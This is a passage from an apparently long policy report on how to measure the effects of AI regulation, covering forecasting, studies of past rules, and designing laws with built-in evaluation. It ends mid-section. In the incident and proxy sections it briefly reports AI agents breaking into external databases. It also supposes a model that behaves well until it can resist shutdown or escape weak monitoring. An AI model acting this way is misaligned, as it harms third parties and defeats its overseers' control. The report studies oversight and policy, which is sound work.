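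A panel that underestimates AI progress could either underestimate or overestimate the effect of a pause. If dangerous AI is closer than the panel thinks, the status quo is riskier than it estimates. A pause could then prevent more harm, but one that starts next year could also come too late.

### AI forecasters and causal questions

An AI system reached parity with superforecasters on ordinary questions in July 2026, on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity means the two are statistically indistinguishable. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's contest that summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

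The evidence on conditional questions is older and less encouraging. Alexander reports that in the institute's test about a year ago, the models did not seem to fully understand conditional questions. A new benchmark should measure this better within months. Until then, good results on ordinary questions only weakly support AIRO's conditional forecasts.

For causal questions, the institute is using Freeciv, where researchers can observe both potential outcomes. Suppose they want to know whether signing a peace treaty on turn 100 helps a player survive until turn 200. If most players who sign are already losing, few of them may survive even if treaties help. Researchers can reload the game at turn 100 many times, force the treaty in half the runs and block it in the others. This gives them the correct answers to both the conditional question and the causal one, so they can score an AI on each.

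The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander argues that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both. This is uncertain because Freeciv has fixed rules that an AI can learn, whereas nobody knows how rival governments would react to a pause.

### Why a good record may not carry over to catastrophes

Forecasting contests barely penalise large errors about rare events. They often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true risk of a large epidemic is 1.5 per cent a year and someone forecasts 0.3 per cent, this fivefold error worsens their expected score by only (0.015 − 0.003)², or about 0.00014.

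For comparison, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) reports a difference 100 times larger, about 0.015, between two older AI models on ForecastBench. A forecaster could therefore rank first while misjudging the probability of every catastrophe on the list by a factor of five.

Waiting for the outcome helps little in judging these forecasts. A decade without such an epidemic would be only slight evidence that the annual risk is 0.3 per cent rather than 1.5 per cent, because the chance of such a decade is 97 per cent at the lower risk and 86 per cent at the higher.

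Forecasters also get no feedback on distant outcomes in time to learn from it. They have no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas they can start from past frequencies when they forecast elections or share prices.

### How far estimates of catastrophe diverge

Experts disagree widely, as they have so little feedback to correct their forecasts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants usually see the group's answers and then revise their own. The survey's figures are far higher than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

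| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's expert panel (median) | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| | | By 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO's four AI models (median) | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | By 2050 | 6% |
| Amodei | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |
| MIT survey | Catastrophic outcomes, in each of 18 of 24 areas of AI risk | Next five years | At least 10% |

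Forecasts vary partly because they define catastrophe differently, and some set the bar much lower than the death of a tenth of humanity. For instance, a study described in the International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gave a 20 per cent chance of AI doing something catastrophic within five years, with a million deaths as one threshold.

But different definitions can't explain the gap between Amodei and the institute's experts. Extinction is a stricter condition than the death of 10 per cent of people, so if they held the same beliefs, Amodei's number would be lower than the experts'. Instead, it is about 12 times their figure for 2050. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

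These differences also change the estimated effect of a pause. If a pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points under the experts' estimate and by 2.5 points under Amodei's.

### Reasons to use the forecasts anyway

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes from problems like these that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. But a legislator who ignores them still has to vote based on some view of the risk, even an unstated one. Governments already rely on estimates for events with little history. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

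Numbers are also easier to check than words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 1 per cent and another 20 per cent. Explicit forecasts let people find inconsistencies and see what would change someone's mind. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and one who puts it at 10 per cent. Both agree that they would be more worried if someone used AI in a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid.

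Forecasts made by AI are easy to repeat, so officials can see how they change after an incident or the release of a new model. But officials should follow the same forecasting model from week to week. AIRO uses the highest-scoring models available, so its median can jump when a new model replaces an old one, even if the world has not become more dangerous.

Forecasters can also build a track record by predicting intermediate outcomes. The institute's experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can compare these forecasts with the FBI's total. Abaluck suggests scoring forecasts of security incidents short of disaster and of how unreleased models will perform on tests. To choose such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts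 which nearer events would be most informative about the eventual risk from AI.

Abaluck would go further and let forecasts trigger a pause. AI evaluators with access to developers' code and research notes would estimate the risk of specific disasters if development continued, and regulators would step in when the estimate passed a threshold. Abaluck accepts that decision makers would learn more from forecasts of how each possible regulation would change the risk, but expects those forecasts to depend heavily on the regulation's details. A forecast of high risk could therefore justify acting quickly without showing whether a pause would work better than alternatives such as stricter security or a cap on research compute.

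## What can be measured from AI rules already in force?

Some AI rules have been in force long enough for researchers to estimate their effects from records instead of forecasts. These studies usually compare places the rule covered with places it did not, both before and after it began.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose several states pass a law to reduce AI-generated material in political campaigns. These invented figures give the share of campaign posts made with AI:

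| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that passed the law | 6% | 9% | +3 points |
| Other states | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

AI use rose 3 points in the states that passed the law and 5 points in the states that didn't. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an effect of 3 − 5 = −2 points. Comparing the states with the law before and after it passed would give +3 points, because that leaves out the rise that happened everywhere. The states with the law also started out 1 point higher, so comparing the two groups only after the law would give −1 point.

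This answer is right only if AI use in the states with the law would also have risen by 5 points without it. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. Lasting differences between the states cancel out, such as campaigns in one group always having more money and so always using more AI. But if the states with the law had unusually competitive elections in the year it began, the estimate would mix the effects of the law and the elections.

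Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before it. An event study does this by estimating the gap between the groups separately for each day, month or quarter, before and after the law. If the gap is steady until the law starts and then changes, the parallel trends assumption is more believable. An event study also shows whether an effect grows or fades. It can mislead if people change their behaviour before the start date because they know the law is coming.

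### State laws on AI in campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 American states passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require campaigns to label it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025. The researchers ran detection software on the websites, emails and posts on X that they could find, and scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Fourteen states had such a law for only part of the period, so the researchers could compare candidates in the same state with and without one, while allowing for nationwide changes.

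Across all offices, the estimated effect was −0.018 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023). The researchers describe this as no overall association, but the interval is wide compared with average scores in 2024, which were between 0.05 and 0.07 for every type of race. The data are compatible with the laws having eliminated nearly all AI content or having increased it by a third.

For the 817 federal candidates, the estimate was −0.035, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005. This would mean the laws removed more than half of the AI content in a typical House campaign. An effect that large is hard to believe because most of the laws cover only deceptive material, and many apply only in the last one to four months before an election. Comparisons within a state over time also depend on just nine special elections in 2023 and 2025, because 938 of the 956 federal candidates the researchers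 set out to study ran in 2024. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the laws changed what candidates did.

A simpler regression in the same study gives a result in the opposite direction. After adjusting for party, funding, incumbency and type of race, Gueorguieva and colleagues found about 6 per cent more AI content among candidates in states with labelling laws than in states with no law, and 15 per cent more in states with bans. Perhaps states were more likely to pass a law if their campaigns already used a lot of AI.

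The outcome is also much broader than what the laws regulate. If 2 per cent of AI content in campaigns were deceptive, a law that eliminated all the deceptive content would lower the total by only 2 per cent, which this study could not detect.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. The ban is useful to researchers because it came suddenly and neighbouring countries kept their access.

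*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. It used public records of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced Italian users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and the effect then shrank. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving them code that they could not recognise as faulty.

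The researchers' event study showed no sign that less experienced Italians were already on a different path before the ban. The researchers also ran placebo tests, as if the ban had started a week earlier or just before Easter 2022. These tests found almost no effect, so the approach of Easter probably does not explain the result.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a more dramatic finding, that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent for two working days. That figure referred to software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The paper tested four measures of output in two groups of users, and this was the only significant result of the eight. If the ban had done nothing and the eight tests were independent, there would still be a 34 per cent chance of at least one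 significant result. The 2024 version, which replaces it, corrects for the number of tests.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over 16 weeks, using 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT lowered coding productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. They also found that access raised productivity most among novices, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced users did better without it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short because programmers work in cycles of design, testing and feedback. This is plausible, but a longer period also leaves more time for something else to change in only one country.

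A large sample of programmers does not solve that problem, because a single decision cut off all of Italy. Anything else that happened only in Italy that week would have affected all the Italian users at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky nevertheless calculate their margins of error as if differences between users were the main source of chance variation.

Other studies used comparisons that depend less on countries being alike. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared companies within Italy and found that those more exposed to generative AI underperformed those less exposed by around 9 per cent during the ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company, and found that the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts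 during the ban. News about the company cannot easily explain this, because it reached both groups.

### Building a comparison country

When no single country is a good match, the synthetic control method builds a comparison from a weighted mix of others. A researcher might find that a mix of 60 per cent France and 40 per cent Spain tracked Italy closely for months before the ban, and use that mix to predict what would have happened in Italy without the ban. The estimated effect is the gap between what happened in Italy and the prediction. The assumption is that the mix would have kept matching Italy if there had been no ban.

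In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more general version of this method to test whether Italians were evading the ban. They predicted Italian activity from that of other EU countries. On a 100-point scale, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the prediction on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent. The prediction relied on less than three weeks of data from before the ban, a short time to establish a match, but the sudden jump in searches is hard to explain otherwise.

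Programmers could also switch to rival chatbots or to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not cover. The studies therefore estimate the effect of a ban that people could easily get around, not the effect of having no AI. They also provide little evidence about the losses a development pause would cause, since a pause could leave every existing model in use. The finding most relevant to a pause is that people began looking for ways around the ban within days.

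### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, so researchers have had years to study it. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a global cloud-computing provider, covering tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021, to compare EU firms with American firms in the same industry. They estimate that, two years after the law took effect, it had led EU firms to store about 26 per cent less data and do 15 per cent less computing.

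The chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* supports the causal reading, because the gap between EU and American firms was roughly steady before the law and then widened for nearly two years. The results were similar when Demirer and colleagues left out firms that used several cloud providers, so EU firms were probably not just moving their data to a competing provider. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22 per cent but total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend.

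The researchers excluded multinational companies to keep the two groups separate, since those companies might have been subject to the law on both sides of the Atlantic. Doing the same in a study of frontier AI would leave almost no companies to study, because the leading developers sell their models around the world. The researchers also did not measure the law's benefits for privacy. A study of an AI safety law could similarly produce a good estimate of the law's costs to companies without measuring how much it improves safety.

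### Why frontier safety laws are harder to study

Very few companies build frontier models, which makes it hard to distinguish a law's effect on them from chance. Researchers often test a synthetic control estimate by pretending that each unregulated unit was the regulated one and checking how often the gap between the unit and its synthetic control is as large as the real one. With Italy and 24 other countries, the real gap would be the largest of the 25 by chance 4 per cent of the time. With one regulated developer and four others, it would be the largest by chance 20 per cent of the time. If a law covers all the leading developers, there is no comparison group.

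Companies also tend to act before a law applies to them. The EU enacted the GDPR two years before it took effect, which gave companies time to prepare. Suppose a developer has 100 security staff when a bill passes, 150 when the law takes effect and 160 a year later. A study that starts on the effective date could attribute at most 10 of the 60 new staff to the law. A study of California's SB 53 may find little change for a different reason. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers that already disclosed the required information in the documents they publish with their models count as complying with that part of the law. The law could still have an effect if it keeps them from ending those disclosures later.

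A law's effect is also hard to estimate when a rise in incidents prompted the law. Suppose the number of serious AI incidents in a state varies around an average of 10 a year, with no trend. After a year with 18, the legislature passes a safety law, and the next year there are 11. The law seems to have prevented 7 incidents, although the number would probably have fallen back towards 10 without it. Comparing the state with others helps only if they had an equally bad year and did not pass a law.

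One state's law can also change what companies do everywhere, since a developer is unlikely to train a safer model just for Californians. If a law prevented 10 incidents per million users in California and 8 per million elsewhere, the difference-in-differences estimate would be only 2 per million. Research on the GDPR has a similar difficulty. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) uses visits by non-EU users to non-EU websites as its comparison group, but some of those websites may have followed the law voluntarily. For AI, the comparison group is also shrinking as other states legislate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois, like California, have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI.

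Finally, companies may comply only on paper. Anyone can check whether a large developer has published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but it is much harder to check whether staff follow it when a release is running late. A study that counted every company with a framework as complying would estimate the effect of publishing a framework rather than following it. Some disclosure laws may not even lead to disclosure. Researchers in the campaign study searched the website text of 6,511 candidates and found one statement that a site contained AI content. They found no label on any of 505 posts with images that their software had flagged as AI-made. Most of these candidates may have broken no law, because the laws mainly cover deceptive content, but voters learned almost nothing from disclosures.

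Johnson (2023) reviews research on the GDPR in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and names several of the same difficulties, including the lack of a suitable control group and uneven compliance and enforcement. Johnson adds that the law changed which data researchers could observe. A reporting law would do the same for AI incidents.

### SB 53 after one year

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, Ziosi and 12 co-authors describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, which officials can check. The law is therefore meant to produce information that legislators can use in writing later laws.

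According to the report, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases in the year after SB 53 passed. Models also became much more capable that year, so these incidents do not show that the law failed.

Researchers will not soon be able to estimate the effect of California's AI law from its incident reports. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so outside researchers will not be able to check whether developers with stricter safety practices have fewer incidents. They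 also have no comparable count from before the law, because the law created the reporting system.

Developers must also regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This could be the most useful information, given the worry about AI speeding up AI research, but the summaries are confidential, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that cause harm, according to the same analysis, so the official count may leave out near misses. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents that led to the attorney general's lawsuit, so the count can leave out more than near misses.

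The rules may also change before anyone has measured their effects. A September executive order asked California's state agencies for recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors inside the companies and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November, California released its next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state widens the definition of an incident in 2027, the number of reports could rise even if AI becomes safer. Legislators can avoid some of these problems when they write a law, for example by requiring a count under the old definition alongside the new one.

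### Why the outcome cannot be catastrophe itself

A few quiet years reveal very little about the probability of a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of five years without one is (1 − p)^5. This falls below 5 per cent only when p is more than

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

At 95 per cent confidence, five years without a catastrophe let us rule out only annual probabilities of catastrophe above about 45 per cent. We would need 298 years without one to rule out an annual probability above 1 per cent.

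Measuring the effect of a law is harder still. Suppose a law halves the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 4,700 years of data with the law and another 4,700 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the catastrophe is human extinction, anyone alive to check will find that it has never happened, however high the risk was.

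### What can stand in for catastrophe

Researchers therefore have to measure a proxy, such as the number of smaller incidents. In the simplest case, the calculation has two parts:

effect of the law on risk = effect of the law on the proxy × effect of the proxy on risk

Difference-in-differences might estimate a law's effect on a proxy for risk, such as a developer's security, but the proxy's effect on the risk itself has to come from theory or expert judgement. Combining the two estimates also assumes that the law affects the risk only through the proxy. If a law improves a developer's security but intensifies a race with foreign rivals, a study of security would miss the effect on the race.

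**Incident reports** are useful if small failures have the same causes as large ones. For example, if the same weakness in monitoring would let an AI agent break into a company's database or escape human control, fewer break-ins suggest a lower risk of escape. But the number of reports also depends on how many incidents people notice and disclose. If a law reduced incidents from 100 to 80 but raised the share that companies report from 20 to 50 per cent, the number of reports would double from 20 to 40. Reporting rules have less effect on counts of incidents that victims discover themselves, such as hacks of other companies. Some catastrophes might also have no smaller versions, for instance if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to resist being shut down.

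**Evaluation results** are closer to the danger, because they show what a model can do or how it behaves under test. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's safety framework as a measuring instrument. The framework used test results to place a model at a safety level, which was supposed to reflect an unobservable risk of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asks whether the levels track that risk and whether different evaluators would assign the same one. The results depend on how skilled and inventive the testers are, and people will use a model in situations that nobody tested. Several models that each pass might also be dangerous in combination. During a pause, test results would stay much the same because no stronger models appeared. They would not show whether the first model trained afterwards would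 be safer than it would have been without the pause.

**Safety spending** is easy to add up if companies report it honestly, but they have an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. Even honest figures are better evidence of whether companies responded to a law than of whether the law reduced risk. If a law doubled spending on safety research, the risk might fall a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether current methods can solve the main problems.

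**Security practice** has the clearest link to at least one kind of harm, because thieves who cannot copy a model's weights cannot strip out its safeguards and use it for an attack. A regulator could have the same team of testers try to break into each developer's systems before and after a rule took effect. The results would be harder to game than a written policy. Good security can also help contain a developer's own AI agents, as the lawsuit over OpenAI's testing illustrates. But a developer with excellent security could still release a dangerous model to the public.

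## How can a law be written so that its effects can be measured?

Researchers who study existing AI rules usually have to find a comparison group afterwards, and for frontier developers there may not be one. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing a comparison into the law. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, argue that governments should test rules as drug companies test medicines, by choosing at random whom a rule covers. The legislature still passes the law in the ordinary way, and the lottery only settles details such as who must comply first or whom inspectors visit.

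| Device | Comparison it creates | Data it needs | How companies could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start dates staggered at random | Early starters with late starters, until the late ones start | The same outcomes for both groups, beginning before the first start date | Move the regulated work to a partner that starts later |
| Random selection for audits | Audited companies with the rest | Outcomes that do not come from the audits | Tidy up before an expected visit, or win over the auditor |
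| Size or compute threshold | Companies just above the line with those just below | Size and outcomes on both sides of the line | Stay just under the line, or split in two |
| Pilot or sandbox | Participants with applicants who lost a lottery for places | Outcomes for both groups, during and after the pilot | Behave unusually well until the pilot ends |
| Expiry date tied to an evaluation | Companies whose duties have lapsed with those still bound, if expiry is staggered | Outcomes before and after expiry | Do the minimum and wait for the law to lapse |

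### Starting some companies first

With staggered start dates, every company eventually comes under the law, so nobody permanently goes without its protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission once did the reverse, lifting a rule for some companies first. The rule restricted short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. Abramowicz and colleagues describe how the commission ranked 3,000 companies by stock exchange and trading volume, then exempted every third one from May 2005 to August 2007. This method worked much like a lottery, though the selection was not strictly random.

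The restrictions reduced short selling by about 8 per cent but did not change the gap between buying and selling prices, a common measure of trading costs. These findings weakened the more extreme claims on both sides, but they did not settle whether to keep the rule, since supporters could still say that it might steady the market in a crash.

About 1,000 companies were in the exempt group, so no single one could do much to change the result. Abramowicz and colleagues warn that companies in a trial may misreport data or change their behaviour to influence the final policy, though they think this matters less when there are many companies. With six frontier developers, each would supply a sixth of the evidence and would know that the results could shape the final policy.

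### Trials of auditors and inspections

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat is especially relevant to AI because it tested what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

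Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by 80 per cent. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution with a separate survey of both groups. They needed the survey because the more honest auditors reported higher readings. Those readings alone would have made the reform look harmful, just as a reporting law can make AI incidents seem to rise.

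The regulator later tested a market in pollution permits in the city of Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 318 plants had to install continuous monitors, but a lottery put only 162 plants in the market. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. Monitor readings often went missing, and factories blamed their internet connections. According to Think Global Health, the regulator then began to record a high pollution value for every gap and, in Greenstone's words, "suddenly, everyone's monitors started working".

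Random inspections have also made workplaces safer, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7). The same researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent, but that even with such a large sample, there was some doubt about whether the effect was real.

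About a fifth of the selected workplaces never had an inspection, and 24 per cent of those not selected had one within three years, which narrowed the difference between the groups. A comparison like this also leaves out deterrence, because if every employer takes more care in case an inspector comes, injuries fall in both groups.

### The arithmetic of six developers

Suppose a security law initially covers three of six frontier developers, chosen by lottery. After a year, one team of testers attacks all six and counts the serious weaknesses. It finds 2, 3 and 4 at the covered developers, and 20, 30 and 40 at the others.

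If the law had no effect, each developer would have had the same count whether or not the lottery picked it. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three developers from six, and only one of them puts the three lowest counts in the covered group. The one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the law if the law had no effect, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. It would still be 0.05 if the other developers had 2,000 weaknesses each.

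No result can give a lower p-value than that. If even one covered developer has more weaknesses than one of the uncovered developers, the p-value is at least 0.10. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the law does harm, gives 0.10 even for the perfect result.

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 developers, 3 covered | 20 | 0.05 |
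| 6 developers in 3 matched pairs, 1 covered in each | 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 developers, 4 covered | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 developers, 5 covered | 252 | 0.004 |

The statistician Ronald Fisher used an example with eight cups of tea to explain randomised experiments in 1935. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, and Fisher proposed giving her four cups of each kind in random order. If she were guessing, she would have one chance in 70 of sorting them all correctly.

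Abramowicz and colleagues generally recommend matching similar companies before the random draw. With six developers, matching them in pairs makes the groups more alike but leaves only eight possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.125. They point out that 0.05 is an arbitrary standard, and a legislator can reasonably act on weaker evidence. But with three developers in each group, one company's unusually bad year could account for much of the difference between the groups.

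### What repeated audits add

Auditing each developer many times measures its behaviour more precisely. Suppose a developer breaks a security rule in 10 per cent of its internal projects. A random check of 50 projects would usually give an estimate between 2 and 18 per cent, and a check of 500 would usually give one between 7 and 13 per cent. However, extra audits do not add developers, so if the lottery assigned the law to whole companies, there are still only 20 possible assignments.

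To get more possible assignments, the regulator has to randomise within each developer. For each one, it could choose six months of the year at random for intensive inspections and make only routine checks in the other six. There are 924 ways to choose six months from 12, so even one developer could yield a p-value as low as about 0.001. Comparing each developer with itself also removes the effect of lasting differences between developers.

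This design estimates only what intensive inspections add to a law that is already in force, not the effect of the law itself. If staff who become careful in March are still careful in April, the difference between the months will understate what the inspections add. The regulator could use longer blocks of time, but then there would be fewer of them to randomise.

### Thresholds with few companies near them

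A threshold can assign companies to a rule almost at random when many companies are close to it. If a rule applies to employers with 50 or more staff, thousands of companies may have 49 or 50, and the two groups are probably similar. Researchers can then look for a jump in outcomes at the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity.

SB 27, the California pacing bill, sets its threshold at $1 billion of annual spending on frontier research and development. Suppose the two developers closest to the threshold spend $0.7 billion and $1.6 billion, and have 6 and 9 security incidents. The larger one would probably have had more incidents even without the law. If incidents normally rise by 5 for every extra $1 billion, we would expect 10.5 at the larger developer, so the law seems to have prevented 1.5. If they normally rise by 2, we would expect 7.8, so the law seems to have caused 1.2.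 We cannot tell which assumption is right from two companies. Adding developers that spend $20 billion would mean comparing companies that have little in common.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to companies near the threshold, while most of the concern is about companies far above it. Thresholds may still be a sensible way to decide whom a law covers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends them for rules such as registration, where a badly placed threshold would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. But to learn anything from a threshold, the legislature must also collect data from companies below it.

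### Sandboxes and expiry dates

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product on a limited number of users under supervision. Britain's financial regulator set one up in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue for the same approach to AI. In the model, developers expect less harm to others than the public does, and the regulator cannot observe what they believe, so it cannot set a tax that reliably corrects their decisions. The best policy in the model is for the regulator either to approve a system or to order a test, choose the number of users in it, and decide on full release afterward.

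In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning anything from a test with m users is (m/k)^a, where k is the number of users that guarantees an answer and a is between 0 and 1. If k is a million and a is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10 per cent chance of being informative. They also assume that withdrawing a system ends its effects. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for a system that has escaped human control or had its weights stolen.

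Companies that volunteer for a regulatory sandbox may be more careful than those that don't, so comparing the two groups could mislead. A regulator can avoid this problem by inviting more applicants than it has places, choosing among them by lottery, and comparing those admitted with those turned away. The result will hold for companies that would volunteer, but perhaps not for the others that a compulsory rule would cover.

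An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider a law, but it can also weaken the law. A company is less likely to build an expensive security system if its duties may end in two years. Abramowicz and colleagues suggest "self-executing" experiments, in which the statute states in advance which results will extend the law and which will end it. That could help when legislators would otherwise ignore the evidence. With few developers, however, the condition for extending the law may be impossible to meet. If a law covered three of six developers and would lapse unless an evaluation found a p-value below 0.05, it would lapse however well it worked.

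It is safer to keep a frontier AI law in force and require regular reviews. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as part of its default approach to new technologies, because regulators know little at first and conditions keep changing.

### A draft evaluation clause

For a law on frontier developers' security, the clause might read:

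1. Baseline data: Within 60 days of passage, every developer that spends more than $500 million a year on AI research shall give the agency its security records for the 12 months before the bill's introduction. The agency shall test each developer's security before the start date.
2. Outcomes: The evaluator shall measure the share of test attacks that reach a model's weights, the time each developer takes to notice an attack, and the number of intrusions that outside victims report. The agency may add measures but may not drop or redefine these before the review.
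3. Reporting: Developers on both sides of the law's size threshold shall report every quarter. The agency shall count a missing report as a failed test.
4. Independent evaluator: The agency shall assign testers to developers by lot and pay them from a levy on all developers. A second team shall repeat a random 20 per cent of the tests.
5. Review: The evaluator shall publish its findings and anonymised data two years after the start date. The legislature shall vote on the law within 90 days, and the law shall remain in force until it does.

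The baseline begins before the bill's introduction because developers may improve their security as soon as a law looks likely. If a law limited research to a fraction of its past level, developers would also have a reason to inflate their records, which is harder to do with old records than new ones. Without a legal duty to keep them, useful records may not exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

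Legislators should name the outcomes early because companies will have preferences about which outcomes are measured once they see the results. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a company that argues for a higher death toll in the definition of catastrophe so that its system falls into a lower risk class. The rules on testers' pay and random rechecks are based on the Gujarat trial, and the rule on missing reports is based on the Surat trial.

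Abramowicz and colleagues would also require agencies to publish a "randomization impact statement" with each new rule. The statement would describe the experiment and its results, or explain why the agency didn't run one. Acceptable reasons would include that the rule was urgent or that a trial could not be informative. A regulator of frontier AI could often give either reason.

### Should legislators wait for better evidence?

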